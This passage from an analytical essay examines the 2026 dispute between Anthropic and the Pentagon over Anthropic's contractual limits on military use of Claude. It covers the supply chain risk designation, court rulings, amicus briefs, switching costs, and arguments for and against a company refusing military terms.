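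Lin wrote that making a public example of a company works by deterring others. Even if the dispute was only about a contract term, as the D.C. Circuit held, the Pentagon had reason to consider the effect on its next supplier.

Contractors paid part of the cost of removing Claude, whereas the test also assumes that the buyer pays the whole switching cost. According to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), companies use Claude to write code at every level of their products and often cannot tell which parts it wrote. The Pentagon's rules cover anything a contractor uses to perform a contract, so a company that never sold Claude to the military might still have to search its products for it. These costs gave Anthropic little leverage because the officials who decided to switch did not pay them directly.

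A company that refuses loses the contract and risks punishment, but it may gain customers, staff or legal protection. For Anthropic, the punishment mattered far more than the contract. Its 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, but the company feared that the government's measures would cost it billions, including 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients.

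The evidence of gains is weaker. Claude became the most popular app in Apple's store after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, but this may have brought in little business revenue. Lin's injunction gave Anthropic legal protection, but a company that quietly accepted the clause would not have needed it. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic keep staff who joined because of its stated purpose, though nobody has published figures that would show this.

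### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Anthropic has never claimed a right to run military operations. In a February 26 statement, Amodei said the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But the company told Lin that dropping its two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Beck (2026) reports in *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* that the company also claims in its lawsuit a constitutional right to express its views on what its product cannot safely do.

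The Pentagon holds that no supplier may veto lawful operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. In his risk memo, Michael objected to terms that would restrict the military beyond what the law requires.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration, filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its position is more moderate than Hegseth's. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the institute's Joel Thayer agrees with Lin that national security cannot end judicial review, and says a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. He thinks people accountable to voters should set the terms of war, and that a supplier able to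 withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

Four technology trade associations, including TechNet, supported Anthropic for commercial reasons. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, and companies usually sell those products on their standard terms. The associations warn that companies will reconsider selling to the government if an agency can treat a dispute over such terms as a threat to national security. They take no position on whether Anthropic's two limits are wise.

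Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also backed Anthropic in a brief listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would discourage debate among the people who best understand how AI could lead to "catastrophic misuse". Their support shows that some staff at Anthropic's rivals are also concerned about military AI, but 38 people are a tiny part of the industry.

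"Veto" overstates the power Anthropic had. Its limits were promises in a contract, and it could neither see violations nor block them. The Pentagon had also agreed to those limits, so the decision was made by accountable officials, as Thayer wants. His argument is stronger for future versions of a model, because the military will want to replace an old version and the supplier decides how to train the new one. The D.C. Circuit relied on this point, writing that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

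Thayer accepts that a company can refuse to sell, and the Pentagon accepts that it can choose another supplier. The remaining dispute is over whether a company may sell with conditions and then hold the government to them. Officials can avoid this dispute by rejecting the conditions before the government depends on the product. Because the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's conditions and only later asked the company to drop them, its complaint about being held hostage is weaker.

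### Other ways a red line could last

A company can lose its contract and still influence the rules for other companies. Anthropic's red lines could outlast its contract in four ways.

If every approved supplier insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching suppliers, and each company would have the leverage of a sole supplier. There is some evidence that rivals copy red lines. OpenAI claimed red lines similar to Anthropic's when it signed with the Pentagon. Within three days it also won tighter surveillance terms, which Anthropic's public dispute probably made easier to get.

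However, xAI accepted "all lawful purposes", and the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier to get around a red line that other companies share. It could also use open models. Rivals that agreed on terms together could face antitrust claims. The designation makes copying Anthropic's red line even riskier. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

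Of these routes, only a statute would restrict the military whichever companies it bought from, even under an "any lawful use" clause. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved limits, with Republican support, less than four months after Hegseth excluded Anthropic.

But the committee's limits on weapons were looser than Anthropic's, and negotiators may have weakened or dropped them. Lawyers could also stretch a statute's wording, as they did with phone records.

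The courts are more likely to protect a company from punishment for setting a red line than to make the Pentagon accept it. Lin's ruling would make it harder for the government to punish a supplier for speaking publicly about its terms, but would still let the Pentagon buy elsewhere. That could encourage more companies to state their limits, since they would lose only the contract by refusing.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling supports the opposite conclusion. According to the trade association CCIA, the majority read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as skillfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. Neither meaning requires bad intent, so a company that openly enforces its terms can qualify as a supply chain risk. Henderson argued that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", limit it to subversive and deceptive acts.

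The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections later, so a future defense secretary could threaten a company with immediate exclusion during contract talks. A rehearing by the full court, which Morse expects, would therefore affect every AI supplier's bargaining power.

Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's Mythos model after Hegseth excluded the company, and TechNet cites an April report that Trump thought a deal with the Pentagon was possible. But the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, so interest in Mythos had not settled the dispute over terms. The B-1 bomber was reinstated under a new president, but Rockwell had not asked for limits on how the Air Force could use it.

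The supplier could come back without its terms. There is perhaps a 35 to 50 percent chance that military staff can use Claude on a classified network in January 2030. For Claude to return with both limits intact, the Pentagon would also have to drop its standard clause or make an exception. If it did so in about half the cases in which Claude returned, the chance of a return with both limits would be roughly 20 percent.

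### The argument against refusing

A company that refuses may leave the work to a supplier that cares less. Palantir replaced Google on Maven, and after Anthropic's removal the Pentagon could turn to xAI, whose public terms contain no limits. A supplier that stays can train its models to refuse dangerous requests, post cleared staff to military commands and warn officials when a system is unreliable.

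The strength of this argument depends on what the company can do by staying. Anthropic had little chance to catch a violation of its limits. OpenAI has more reason to stay if its safeguards let it check for violations itself. For a company that can't check, accepting "any lawful use" would mostly mean giving up its right to object.

The argument can also justify accepting almost anything, because there is nearly always a less careful competitor. If the Pentagon knows that a company will never leave, it has little reason to respect that company's limits. OpenAI's additional surveillance terms suggest that one company's refusal can help those that stay. The Pentagon had just lost a supplier over surveillance, and OpenAI was losing users over the same issue, so both had reason to strengthen the wording. OpenAI might have gotten those terms anyway, but it agreed to weaker ones on February 27.

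Refusing does the most harm when the replacement is much less careful and the departing company had substantial control over how the military used its product. Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 had little such control, so their departures probably removed fewer safeguards than the argument suggests, although any caution trained into Claude left with it. A company that can block or at least detect misuse gives up more by leaving. It also has more bargaining power while it is the only approved supplier, and could then ask for access to usage records as well as a promise in the contract.
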